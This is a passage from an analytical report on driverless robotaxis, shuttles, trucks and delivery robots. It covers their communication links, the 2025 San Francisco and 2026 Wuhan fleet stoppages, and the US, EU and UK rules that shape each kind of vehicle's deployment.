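Complexity alone did not decide which vehicles reached scale first. Robotaxis face the most complex driving environment, followed by shuttles and then trucks. Yet by late 2026 robotaxis were a mass service in California, while Aurora's trucks ran on ten routes and most driverless shuttles were still in trials.

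Perrone's date for robotaxis is partly defensible. He counts a service as fully commercial only if it needs little or no remote help, and he regarded Waymo's 2024 service as closer to a pilot. Waymo's remote team still deals with a stop about every 200 miles, which gives his view some support. But this doesn't explain why shuttles, which have a much lower complexity score, have fallen so far behind robotaxis.

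Paxton's explanation for the trucks is that people find motorways easy because the driving is dull, whereas an automated system has to be judged by its rare catastrophic failures. Those failures are worse at high speed, and worse still with a heavy trailer. Waymo is a good test of this because its freeway and street services share a company, a car, a regulator and a budget. It opened freeways to the public years after streets, then lost them twice in one year. Freeway surroundings are mostly simpler than those on streets, so the most likely reason for the difference is speed and the harm a mistake can do at that speed.

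Waymo's failures suggest an amendment, though, because they happened around cones and police officers, which are rare scenes that an average score for the whole domain hides. A freeway may well deserve 0.4 for nearly all of its miles and close to 1 for the few where such scenes occur, which are the ones the state acted on.

Stopping safely is also harder for trucks. A robotaxi that can't continue can usually pull over, but a stranded truck may block several lanes or other drivers' view of the road. Someone then has to put out warning devices, which Paxton names as a major issue in Aurora's rollout.

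Lack of money is a rival explanation for the setbacks in driverless trucking. Paxton describes the industry in the early 2020s as a graveyard: Starsky Robotics and Locomation shut down, Embark collapsed after going public, and Kodiak left the interstates to haul sand for oil and gas wells. Perhaps the truck companies ran out of funds while they still had ideas to try. However, Waymo also dropped its truck programme, even though Alphabet funded both that and its ride service. That counts against money as the main cause, although Waymo may have seen a bigger market in rides.

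Perrone blames the shuttles' difficulties on the cost of custom vehicles, low speeds, accidents and the need for special permission to use public roads. Low speed is probably the most important of these, because it makes a shuttle safer but also less useful, since passengers could cycle about as fast as its 15 km/h. Neither severity nor money explains the difficulties very well. Shuttles are slow, and Perrone gives the fixed-route kind the same severity as a private car.

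The companies also choose how much of a domain to take on. Perrone's model has a separate factor for this, which multiplies a vehicle's complexity by 0.3 if it keeps to 30% of the possible conditions. A robotaxi restricted in that way scores 0.27, compared with 0.5 for an unrestricted shuttle. The restriction is commercially practical in dense cities, where a small area can hold plenty of customers. A robotaxi company can remove a bad junction from its map and keep selling rides around it, but a truck from Dallas to Houston has to get through every mile of its route, including any stretch where a crew has put out cones that night.

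Trucks are slow to start, but each one drives a lot once it is running. Aurora said in 2025 that its busiest truck had covered nearly 18,000 miles in a month, and Paxton expects production to rise to 1,000 trucks in 2027. If all of them kept up that pace, which is unlikely, they would drive nearly 18 million miles a month. By Hubbard's figures, Waymo's cars drove about 11 million miles a month in California in the third quarter of 2026.

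## Which vehicles need to communicate with roads and other vehicles?

A heavy truck on a wet motorway may need to see more than 240 m ahead, but its sensors can't see through the trailer in front. A vehicle further up the road can send it a radio message past that trailer. Among driverless vehicles, only trucks in close convoy need messages from other vehicles to work. Every driverless service also depends on a link to its own operator, and problems with that link seem to have left robotaxis stopped in the road in San Francisco and Wuhan.

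### Three links under one name

V2X covers links to other vehicles, to road equipment and to a network, so someone who says driverless vehicles "need V2X" could mean any of them.

Vehicles with a vehicle-to-vehicle link broadcast their position, speed, heading and braking to others nearby, typically ten times a second, without using a phone network. *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists what these messages can reveal, such as an object hidden from a vehicle's own sensors or a car braking several places ahead. The messages have to arrive quickly because they go out of date. A truck at 105 km/h travels 2.9 m in 100 milliseconds, so if a message takes that long, the position it gives is 2.9 m behind the truck.

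Road equipment can send the colour of a traffic signal and the time until it changes, or report a pedestrian that a roadside camera detects but the vehicle can't. A countdown to green only helps the vehicle choose its speed, so a delay does little harm, but a pedestrian warning has to arrive as quickly as a message from another vehicle. If the equipment stops transmitting, a vehicle with cameras can read the signal itself.

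The operator link runs over the mobile network and carries trip requests, camera images, the vehicle's requests for help and the remote staff's answers. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies to ask about the delay on this link, among other things. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports average one-way delays of about 100 to 300 milliseconds. The highest worst-case figure was 500 milliseconds, from the shuttle company May Mobility. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Waymo, which told a Senate hearing that month that some of its remote staff work in the Philippines, puts its median delay at about 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 from abroad.

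The extra 100 milliseconds is probably not a serious risk for remote assistance, although the senator's office treats it as one. If a helper takes five seconds to look at the images and answer, a car moving at 50 km/h travels about 4 m during the two transmissions and 69 m during those five seconds. No plausible link is therefore fast enough to help a moving car out of an emergency, and remote assistance suits only vehicles that can safely wait for an answer.

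Delay matters much more if the remote worker is driving. Tesla told the office that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph. Research cited by the office suggests that remote driving can become dangerous at a delay of 300 milliseconds, and a car going 10 mph moves 1.3 m in that time.

Helpers can also be wrong. All seven companies said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the office points to a case in which a helper gave a Waymo car incorrect information and the car then illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. A faster connection would have prevented this only if the helper was looking at an outdated image, which the office raises as a possibility but doesn't establish.

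| Link | What it carries | How fast it must be | What happens when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other vehicles | Position, speed, braking | About a tenth of a second | A convoy must open its gaps; other vehicles rely on their sensors |
| Road equipment | Signal timing, hidden objects, requests for a green light | Seconds for signal timing, a tenth of a second for hazards | Cameras read the signal; a bus waits at red |
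| Operator | Trips, images, questions, advice | Seconds for advice, a few tenths for remote driving | The vehicle drives on until it needs help, then waits or pulls over |

### What each kind of vehicle uses

American robotaxis drive using their own cameras, radar and maps, and receive trips and advice over a link to their operator. They read traffic signals with their cameras. Several Chinese cities have put cameras and radio units at junctions, which can help a robotaxi detect more of what is there. Robotaxis in those cities also carry a full set of sensors, so the roadside equipment is useful but not required.

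Buses gain the most from road equipment. With signal priority, a bus can request a longer green or shorter red from the next traffic signal. Human-driven buses can do this too, and a bus that gets no reply just runs late. Mercedes-Benz went further with its Future Bus, which received its route and station locations from equipment in its bus lanes. Shuttles often rely on communication networks too. *Scan and Review of Autonomous Shuttle Operation and Other Personal Transportation Options* (Elefteriadou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) concluded that 5G is crucial for the smooth operation of driverless shuttles, though a service can need 5G to keep to its timetable without needing it to avoid hitting anyone.

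Sidewalk robots are the easiest to help remotely. At 6 km/h, a robot moves half a metre in 300 milliseconds, so a person can reasonably steer it across a difficult kerb over a phone connection. If the connection drops, the robot can stop within a couple of metres, though it may then block the footpath.

Aurora's trucks drive singly, so they need the operator link but no messages from other trucks.

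| Vehicle | Other vehicles | Road equipment | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi in the United States | Absent | Absent | Required |
| Robotaxi in a Chinese city with roadside sensing | Useful | Useful | Required |
| Driverless bus or shuttle | Absent | Useful | Required |
| Road delivery vehicle | Absent | Absent | Required |
| Sidewalk robot | Absent | Absent | Required |
| Single truck | Absent | Absent | Required |
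| Trucks in close convoy | Required | Useful | Required |

"Required" in the last column means that the service can't run for long without the link. The vehicle should still be able to stop safely without it.

### Why convoys are different

Trucks that follow each other closely take up less road, and they save fuel because the front truck reduces air resistance for the others. Researchers worked on this idea long before robotaxis. In the PATH project, cars drove themselves close together along a freeway with magnetic markers under its surface.

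Suppose two trucks travel at 105 km/h, or 29.2 metres per second, half a second apart. The gap is then 14.6 m, less than the length of the trailer in front. If the front truck brakes, the gap that the rear truck needs is

g = v × τ + (v² / 2) × (1/a_rear − 1/a_front)

where v is the speed, τ is how much later the rear truck starts to brake, and the two values of a are the braking rates. If the trucks brake equally hard, the second part is zero and the gap is used up only by the delay. A message that takes 100 milliseconds costs 2.9 m of the 14.6 m. If the next four messages are lost as well, the whole half second has gone and the trucks touch. A rear truck that relied on radar alone would first have to notice that the gap was closing, which takes up much of the same half second.

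The second part of the formula can add more distance than the first. If the front truck brakes at 5 m/s² and the rear one manages only 4.5, because its load is heavier or its brakes are worn, the rear truck needs another 9.5 m to stop. With the 100-millisecond delay, the total is 12.4 m, which leaves about 2 m of the gap. So the trucks also have to exchange data on how well they can brake, and the one with the weakest braking should go in front.

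Trucks in a convoy rely on messages for the safety that other vehicles get from following distance. If the messages stop, the rear truck has to drop back at once, and it risks a collision until it does.

### How a vehicle decides whether to believe a message

Anyone with a suitable radio can transmit a false warning, so a receiving vehicle first checks who sent the message. The sender signs each message with a secret key and attaches a certificate, a digital document in which a trusted authority vouches for that key. The receiver checks that the signature matches, that the certificate is in date and that the authority has not withdrawn it. The certificate also limits which messages its holder may send, so an ordinary car's certificate doesn't let it claim an ambulance's right to a green light.

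A certificate proves that the sender is a legitimate vehicle, but that vehicle can still send wrong data. Its satellite positioning may drift between tall buildings, or somebody may have tampered with its computer. The receiver checks whether the message is plausible. A truck that reports a speed of 105 km/h should move 2.9 m between messages a tenth of a second apart. If its reported position jumps 30 m, which would require a speed of over 1,000 km/h, the receiver can discard the message. The receiver can also look for the truck with its own radar.

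Protecting privacy makes the checks harder. If a car always used the same certificate, anyone with enough receivers could track it around a city, so vehicles hold several certificates and switch between them. An attacker who extracts all of a car's certificates could use them at the same time to imitate a queue of traffic.

A message is most valuable when it describes something the receiver's own sensors can't detect, but then those sensors can't confirm it either. A sensible rule is to let an unconfirmed message make a vehicle more careful but never less. The vehicle can slow down for a reported obstacle behind a bend, since a false report would only delay it by a few seconds, but it should not speed through a junction because it received a message that nothing is coming. Convoys have to break this rule because the rear truck relies on messages from the truck in front to follow more closely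 than it otherwise would. That is tolerable when the same firm owns and maintains both trucks, but much less so when they belong to unrelated firms.

### Does higher automation require connectivity?

Fernández Llorca expects autonomous vehicles to need communication, partly because messages can reach beyond a vehicle's own sensors. Connected vehicles can also pool what they detect and announce lane changes that other vehicles would have to guess. He doesn't think this makes a vehicle less autonomous, since its level of automation is the same whether it learns the colour of a traffic light by radio or by camera.

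If the radio fails, a vehicle that can also read traffic lights with its own sensors loses little, but one that relies on radio alone no longer knows what the light is showing. Zhang and colleagues are enthusiastic about shared sensing, but they say its benefits depend on low delay, synchronised clocks and reliable delivery. Most pedestrians, cyclists and older cars send no messages, so a vehicle that receives nothing from around a corner can't assume the road there is empty and has to be able to cope with whatever comes out.

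Waymo's services run without messages from other vehicles or from the road, which largely settles whether Level 4 needs them. But the need may depend on the road. In *A Taxonomy for Autonomous Vehicles Considering Ambient Road Infrastructure*, Chen and colleagues (2023) thought that the label "Level 4" hides how much help a vehicle gets from its surroundings. They divided Level 4 into five sublevels.

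| Sublevel | Road | Connectivity | What the vehicle meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-A | Dedicated guideway | Complete smart equipment | Exclusive lanes, hardly any pedestrians |
| 4-B | Expressway | Reliable links to vehicles and road | Traffic in one direction, an occasional animal |
| 4-C | Well-structured road | Possibly none | Clear markings and working signals, many pedestrians and cyclists |
| 4-D | Limited-structured road | Usually none | Missing or hidden markings and signs |
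| 4-E | Disorganized area | None | Dense crowds, little room to drive |

A vehicle in a dedicated tunnel may need little more than lane-keeping to count as Level 4, but the same vehicle would be dangerous on a city street. Chen and colleagues give a driverless bus in its own lane, with signal priority, as an example of sublevel 4-A. They want manufacturers to state which sublevels their vehicles can handle, and warn that a system that relies on roadside equipment is inadequate wherever that equipment is missing or broken.

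The scheme is useful for buses and less so for trucks. It assumes reliable communication on expressways, where Aurora's trucks drive without it. Its example for 4-B, an ambulance that changes traffic signals as it approaches, is also odd because expressways generally have no signals. The paper also claimed that Google's cars could not drive where Volvo's trucks do. Waymo disproved this when it opened its freeway service, though it later lost that service. The order from A to E is based on how orderly the road is, so it puts expressways near the easy end and ignores the harm a mistake does at high speed.

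A road's sublevel can also change within hours. Most of San Francisco is 4-C on an ordinary day, but much of it becomes 4-D when a power failure turns off the traffic signals.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

That Saturday, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as drivers in California must, and according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. At some junctions, however, a car sent a request to a remote assistant and waited for confirmation before crossing.

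Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities commission a fuller account. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area, with no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, the remote staff began receiving far more requests than usual, and replies slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. By 11 pm, its cars had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

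Things went wrong so suddenly because a backlog builds quickly once requests for help arrive faster than staff can answer them. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Suppose, for illustration, that each request takes an assistant 30 seconds. The team can then answer 140 a minute. At 130 requests a minute, hardly anybody waits. At 200, the backlog grows by 60 every minute, and after ten minutes a new request waits more than four minutes. A small team can normally serve a large fleet because cars run into difficulty independently of one another, but a power cut gives hundreds of cars the same difficulty at once.

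In its *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), San Francisco's transport agency counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars during the power cut, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Seven of the incidents involved blocked transit vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The agency says it can't use its records to fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, and it thinks staff under-reported the problems because they were busy.

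Accounts differ on whether the phone network was partly to blame. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also took down cellular networks, and LightSource quoted a Waymo spokesperson who blamed some of the delays on the outage's "impact on local connectivity". In its filing to the commission, Waymo mentioned only the volume of requests. The filing is more careful and probably describes the main cause, but a car can block an ambulance whether it can't reach its helpers or they are busy.

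Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stall looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. That seems partly right, but the cars' software made them request confirmation. Waymo had written the confirmation rule for a small early fleet and kept it as the fleet grew. It has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests, and a way to mark a district as blacked out so that cars there request confirmation less often. Both changes make the service depend less on the operator link. Neither deals with an earthquake that also brings down the phone masts, and Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake.

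### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

One evening three months later, many of Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan stopped where they were, including on the ring roads. The cause seems to have been closer to a complete loss of the link. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, puts the number at 80 to 100 and says the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered their minimal risk strategy. Vehicles behind ran into some of the stopped cars, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries.

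Police preliminarily attributed the stoppage to a system fault. Baidu had not published the cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), so the lost cloud link is a likely but unconfirmed explanation. The service stayed shut for four months and resumed in August only in outlying districts.

The cars in Wuhan may have done nothing wrong by the engineers' definition, since a stop in the lane can count as a minimal risk condition. The companies that answered Senator Markey's office said that a vehicle that loses its connection will usually pull off the road and stop. His office objected that this assumes the vehicle can reach the roadside without help. The Wuhan incident suggests that the objection is sound, and that a vehicle must do more than stop to be considered safe without a connection.

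Chinese regulators have moved in that direction. The final draft of a binding national standard, completed in June 2026, requires a driverless vehicle to respond reasonably using its on-board system when communication is unstable or remote help fails. On an elevated road with no shoulder, that probably means driving on to the next exit, which a car can do only if it can drive without a communication link.

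## Which legal barriers does each kind of vehicle face?

Laws on how a company may build a vehicle and what service it may sell create different barriers for each kind of vehicle. Robotaxi companies mostly need permission from states and cities. Transit agencies must meet the conditions attached to public funding. A sidewalk robot's legal position depends on whether local law counts it as a vehicle. Driverless trucks face federal rules that officials wrote for trucks with a person in the cab, and the one on warning triangles took almost four years to resolve.

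### Who regulates what in the United States

Traditionally, the federal government has regulated vehicle design and equipment, states have licensed drivers, and states and cities have shared control of operations, enforcement and liability. *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (Buckley, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study for the transport department of Washington, DC, warns that driverless vehicles blur this division and may leave gaps in oversight. In a driverless vehicle, the driving system is both the driver and part of the equipment, so a state that wants to check the driver's competence has to examine something that federal officials regulate.

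The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle design at the federal level. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet its standards, and NHTSA can force a recall if a vehicle later proves defective. The agency has no standard for how well an automated driving system must drive.

States fill part of that gap with permits, and their requirements vary a lot. California requires robotaxi companies to get the same two permits that Nuro needed. Texas stops its cities from regulating driverless vehicles, and a 2025 law requires companies to get state authorisation for commercial service. In Washington, DC, Buckley and colleagues found several companies testing cars and planning to put them into service as soon as the law allowed.

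Congress could replace this patchwork, but its attempts have stalled. In February 2026 Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told a hearing that it was time for a national framework, according to Transport Topics.

### Robotaxis

Most of Waymo's cars are ordinary production cars with a steering wheel and pedals, so they meet the federal standards. A robotaxi without those controls does not. For example, the standard for car brakes sets how quickly a car must stop but also requires a foot control, so a robotaxi with no pedal fails even if it stops in time. Two more standards cover defrosting, wiping and washing the windscreen so that a driver can see through it, although these robotaxis have no driver.

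A manufacturer can ask NHTSA for a temporary exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. In 2026 the agency granted the first such exemption for commercial service with purpose-built robotaxis, according to *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026), a briefing from the law firm Holland & Knight. NHTSA also opened a second exemption programme, which had mainly served importers, to vehicles built in the United States.

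Exemptions are a stopgap, and NHTSA is revising the standards themselves. Fischer lists eleven under revision. Garner-Bunch (2026) reports in *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal* that at the end of October the agency proposed to drop requirements for manual controls that nobody would use, and to allow blue-green lights that identify a vehicle as driving itself. Two of the eleven standards protect people inside the vehicle during a crash, and changing these calls for more caution because removing the driver does not make passengers less vulnerable to injury.

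Even with a legal car, a robotaxi service needs permission to carry passengers. In California the state grants it, although San Francisco's transport agency licenses the city's ordinary taxis. The agency can complain about robotaxis that block its buses, as it did after the December power cut, but it cannot revoke their permits. The state can revoke them or withdraw permission to use one type of road, as it did with freeways in November.

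After NHTSA warned that driverless vehicles had interfered with emergency operations, members of Congress introduced a bill that would require emergency hotlines, procedures agreed with emergency services, and geofencing to keep the cars out of marked areas. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the bill would also set enforceable performance standards for operators.

### Driverless buses and shuttles

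A transit agency that buys a bus with federal money must meet conditions that don't apply to a robotaxi company. The bus model has to go through a federal testing programme. More than 70% of the value of its parts has to be American, and final assembly has to take place in the United States. The requirements for American parts and assembly were awkward for driverless shuttles, because French companies made many of the shuttles in early trials.

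Federal transit law has also protected workers since 1964. Before an agency receives a grant, it must have arrangements to keep the grant from leaving its employees worse off. An agency could still buy driverless buses, but it might owe retraining or compensation to the drivers they displace, whereas Waymo has no comparable duty to taxi drivers.

Accessibility is probably the hardest barrier, because federal disability rules require a transit agency's staff to help passengers with ramps and with the straps that hold a wheelchair in place. A bus without staff can lower its ramp and announce stops, but nobody is there to fasten the straps, so the agency has to put an attendant on board or find equipment that passengers can use alone. Taxi companies have an easier duty. They may not refuse a disabled passenger who can use an ordinary car, but federal rules do not require them to buy wheelchair-accessible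 vehicles.

Purpose-built shuttles face the same legal barrier over steering wheels and pedals as purpose-built robotaxis. Fischer reports that in September 2026 NHTSA had still not decided on an application to deploy a driverless transit shuttle, although it had already approved a robotaxi.

### Delivery vehicles and sidewalk robots

Road delivery vehicles cleared the design barrier years before robotaxis did. In February 2020 NHTSA gave Nuro an exemption that let its R2 pod operate without mirrors or a windscreen. The exemption also let the rear camera's picture stay on while the pod drove forwards, which the standard forbids because it could distract a driver. The pod carried no people, so NHTSA did not have to consider the safety of occupants. Delivery companies also don't need the licences required for carrying passengers.

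Federal law barely applies to sidewalk robots, because NHTSA regulates vehicles built mainly for public roads, not sidewalks. Nobody has to certify a robot's brakes, and if it hits someone, the company has to report the collision only if a state or city requires it.

States began to write their own rules for delivery robots in 2017, starting with Virginia. Most set a maximum weight and speed, but the limits vary widely. Idaho's weight limit was 36 kg when Touami wrote. Pennsylvania's 2020 law classes the robots as pedestrians, but lets them weigh about 250 kg without cargo and travel at 12 mph on a footpath. At those limits, a robot has about 3,600 joules of kinetic energy, roughly 70 times as much as Idaho's heaviest robot at walking pace.

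Cities have been stricter, usually because of space. In 2017 San Francisco capped the robots at three per company and nine in the whole city, and in 2021 Toronto banned them from its footpaths. The same machine can therefore have a pedestrian's rights in one place and be illegal in another. This is less of a problem for delivery robots than it would be for trucks, because the robots never travel more than a few kilometres and their company can choose which towns to operate in.

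### Trucks and the missing driver

Trucks cross state lines, and a separate federal agency, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), regulates the companies that run them. Its rules cover drivers' qualifications, working hours, roadside inspections and maintenance. Officials wrote these rules on the assumption that a human would be behind the wheel (Lockridge, 2026, *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking*).

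Many of these rules cause no trouble because a truck with no one aboard can't break them. An 11-hour driving limit, for example, doesn't matter when there is no human driver to get tired. Rules that require a driver to do something are harder to meet. A truck driver must check within the first 50 miles that the load is still secure, then check it again at intervals. Sealed trailers that the driver has orders not to open are exempt, which helps companies that haul boxed freight. But a driverless flatbed carrying steel pipes would need someone to meet it on the way to check the load.

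The rule on warning triangles has no such exception. A driver who stops on a highway or its shoulder, other than for traffic, must switch on the hazard lights and put out three reflective triangles or at least six flares within ten minutes. On a divided highway, the driver must place one device within 10 feet of the back of the truck and the others 100 and 200 feet behind it. Near a bend or the crest of a hill, the driver must put a device up to 500 feet back, where approaching traffic can see it.

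The distances give approaching drivers time to react. A car at 65 mph covers 100 feet in about one second and 500 feet in about five. On a straight road in good weather, the extra second or two may make little difference because drivers can easily see the truck itself. Around a blind bend, five seconds is most of the warning a driver gets.

#### The refusal

In January 2023 Aurora and Waymo, which then still had a truck programme, asked FMCSA to let driverless trucks use flashing amber lights on the cab instead of warning devices placed on the road. They needed exemptions from the rule on placing the devices, the rule listing which devices count, and the rule against flashing lights on trucks. The law allows an exemption if it would probably be at least as safe as following the rules.

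The companies offered two studies. In the first, which Waymo paid for, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute had 48 people drive past a stopped truck on a test track. In the second, Aurora parked a truck beside Interstate 45 in Texas and used its sensors to record how more than 7,000 passing vehicles reacted. Both companies concluded that the beacons worked about as well as triangles.

FMCSA denied the companies' request in December 2024 and explained why in *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024). The companies had not specified where the beacons would go or how many there would be, and they wanted permission for "any configuration of similar effectiveness" across the industry. Neither study included a stopped truck with no warning device, so nobody could tell whether drivers had reacted to the beacons or to the truck. In Aurora's test, the beacons drew slightly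 more reactions than triangles overall, but fewer in five of the eight combinations of road and lighting. A person switched on the beacons in both studies, so neither showed that a driverless truck would do it.

On a bend in daylight, all 12 drivers who encountered triangles noticed the truck, but only 9 of the 12 who encountered beacons did. FMCSA called this significantly worse, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. If the two devices were equally visible and three of the 24 drivers missed the truck, all three would be in the same group about one time in five. However, Aurora and Waymo had to show that beacons were as good as triangles, and a test with 12 drivers per device on one bend, which looked gentle on FMCSA's map, could not show that either.

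Aurora challenged FMCSA's decision in the federal appeals court in Washington on 10 January 2025. It said the agency had decided "arbitrarily and capriciously" (Transport Topics, *Aurora Fights FMCSA Ruling on Hazard Warnings*) and that the decision "stifles safety innovation" (Axios, *Autonomous trucking company sues over 1970s safety rules*, 2025).

#### Could an empty truck comply?

Aurora began driverless deliveries in spring 2025 with the triangle rule still in force, so Reason's *The Trump Administration Waives Obscure Safety Rule Blocking Driverless Trucks* (2025) went too far in calling the rule a de facto ban on driverless trucks. Aurora had already said in *Standing Up for Safety* that the refusal would not stop it from complying. After the deliveries began, Land Line's *Aurora deployment prompts questions about warning device regulation* (2025) quoted a spokesperson as saying the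 company had "effective processes for deploying warning devices".

Complying means getting a person to the truck within ten minutes. Someone driving at 60 mph covers 10 miles in that time, so a company would need about 12 people, each covering 10 miles in either direction, for the roughly 240 miles between Dallas and Houston. This estimate ignores the time they take to set off and the chance that they start on the wrong side of a divided highway. A company could do this for a handful of trucks on one route, and the cost per truck would fall as more trucks used the route. It would be impractical on a quiet road with one truck a day. A car could follow each truck instead, but then every trip would need a driver again.

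#### The waiver and the exemption

In October 2025 FMCSA changed course and gave Aurora a three-month waiver to use the beacons. Other companies with Level 4 trucks could use the waiver too (CCJ, *FMCSA grants warning-device waiver to autonomous trucking company*, 2025), and Kodiak did. Aurora said in *An Update on Warning Beacons* that it would drop its lawsuit. FMCSA extended the waiver, and Aurora applied for a five-year exemption.

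The application, as summarised in FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026), relied on the same two studies from 2022 plus the first three months of experience, when 34 trucks drove more than 500,000 miles with no crash while stopped and no fault in the beacons. But the beacons had been on for only about ten hours in total, which is decent evidence that they switch on and stay on but very poor evidence that they prevent crashes. If traffic was as heavy as in Aurora's test on Interstate 45, around 33,000 vehicles passed in those ten hours. Even if the beacons worked so badly that one passing vehicle in 11,000 hit the truck, there would still have been a 5% chance of no crashes in that time.

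The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents truckers who own their trucks, opposed the exemption. It argued that the studies covered too few kinds of bend, hill, weather and trailer, and that Aurora had not shown what would happen when the truck's systems, which are more complex than triangles and depend on electrics, failed. *OOIDA pokes holes in driverless truck exemption request* (2026), from the association's magazine Land Line, reports 364 public comments, many from truck drivers who opposed the request. One commenter, Michael Eaton, argued that triangles are meant to warn people further back as well as to be visible.

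Beacons come on at once, an advantage the truckers' case leaves out. In Aurora's test, about 55 vehicles passed every minute, so if a driver had taken the full ten minutes to set out triangles, about 550 would have passed with only the hazard lights to warn them. The driver would also have been walking beside fast traffic.

FMCSA granted the exemption from 7 October 2026 to 7 October 2031. The terms are set out by Cruz (2026), in *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks*:

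- The beacons must flash amber to the front and rear, meet set brightness levels and have a backup power supply.
- They must come on as soon as possible, and within five minutes at most.
- The truck may not carry passengers or hazardous goods, and must stay within its validated operating domain.
- The company must report every year, and must report certain crashes within five days.

Other companies can join by notifying FMCSA in writing and showing that they meet the conditions. This resolves most of the objections in the 2024 refusal, because FMCSA now knows what the device is, who is using it and what happens when it is on. The objection about bends remains, because the summary of Aurora's application mentions no new test on them. The difference from 2024 was a new federal administration that wanted driverless trucks on the road. It would have helped to require trucks with mapped routes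 to stop on a straight stretch whenever they can still choose where to stop.

### California lets heavy trucks in

Until 2026 California banned companies from testing driverless vehicles heavier than 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), so Aurora and Kodiak tested their trucks in other states. The state's motor vehicle department lifted the ban on 28 April and gave both companies permits in August. The permits require a safety driver at the wheel and bar trucks from roads with speed limits of 25 mph or below, except on a direct route. Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, found that Kodiak was running a handful of trucks, mostly around its office in Mountain View.

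The Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, sued on 5 August, days before the department issued the permits, and asked a court in Alameda County to repeal the rules. They say the department avoided its duty to study and publish the economic effects of driverless heavy trucks and did not properly weigh the danger to other road users. *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (Lockridge, 2026) quotes Kodiak's chief executive, Don Burnette, calling the same rules "a major unlock for freight innovation".

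The union is presumably worried about the next stage, when trucks could run without a driver, since the current rules still require one. Unions had already backed bills to require a person in heavy driverless trucks. The legislature passed them, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. If the Teamsters win in court, the department could carry out the study and adopt the rules again, which would delay the companies but not settle whether trucks may drive without a person on board.

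### What the national strategy plans

On 3 September 2026 the U.S. Department of Transportation published *America Leads* (2026), a plan for all of these vehicles that covers fiscal years 2026 to 2030. It creates no new obligations and does not change the division of powers between the federal government and the states. Fischer's account makes it fairly clear what each party can expect.

| Vehicle | Planned federal action |
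|---|---|
| Robotaxi | Faster exemptions, revised vehicle standards, first steps towards a minimum standard for driving |
| Bus or shuttle | A decision on the pending shuttle exemption, research on access for disabled riders, shuttle trials in national parks |
| Road delivery vehicle | The same changes to vehicle standards as for robotaxis |
| Sidewalk robot | Nothing specific |
| Truck | New FMCSA operating rules, procedures for emergency services, a review of rules on hazardous goods |

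The minimum standard for driving is potentially the most important item, because it would apply to every vehicle on the road and could lead to formal certification. It is also the furthest away, because NHTSA is still preparing a notice that asks for comments on how to test driving ability, and a proposed rule and then a final rule would come after that.

Federal plans include more measures specific to trucks than to other vehicles. FMCSA is drafting rules on how companies must operate, inspect, repair and maintain driverless trucks, which could replace one-off exemptions like the one for beacons. For transit, the government mostly plans research. That may be sensible, since no one has yet shown how an agency can meet its duties to disabled passengers on an unstaffed bus, but it gives agencies little basis for planning.

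### How other countries draw the lines

The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 sorts automated vehicles into use cases by the kind of trip they make rather than by who is at risk. It covers vehicles that carry passengers or goods within a predefined area, vehicles that do so on a predefined route between fixed points, and cars that park themselves in a predefined car park. A robotaxi and a delivery van therefore share a category, as do a shuttle and a motorway truck.

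A manufacturer needs approval before it can sell an autonomous vehicle in the EU, whereas in the US manufacturers certify their own vehicles. When the EU regulation came out in 2022, it limited this approval to 1,500 cars of each type a year. The EU framework excludes vehicles that cannot exceed 25 km/h, so slow shuttles and sidewalk robots need national approval. Each member state decides which services may run on its roads.

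Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates the vehicle from the service more cleanly than American law does. The government authorises the vehicle, holds a named company responsible for how it drives, and licenses the operator if the vehicle runs with nobody in charge on board. A company that wants to carry passengers can apply for a separate permit that replaces taxi, private hire and bus licensing. Before granting it, the government must get the local taxi authority's consent if the service resembles a taxi, and must consider how far the permit will help designers learn to serve older and disabled passengers. Britain therefore treats a robotaxi and a small driverless bus under one scheme, while a freight truck never needs the passenger permit. Ministers planned to start the permit scheme in spring 2026 and bring in the rest of the Act in the second half of 2027.

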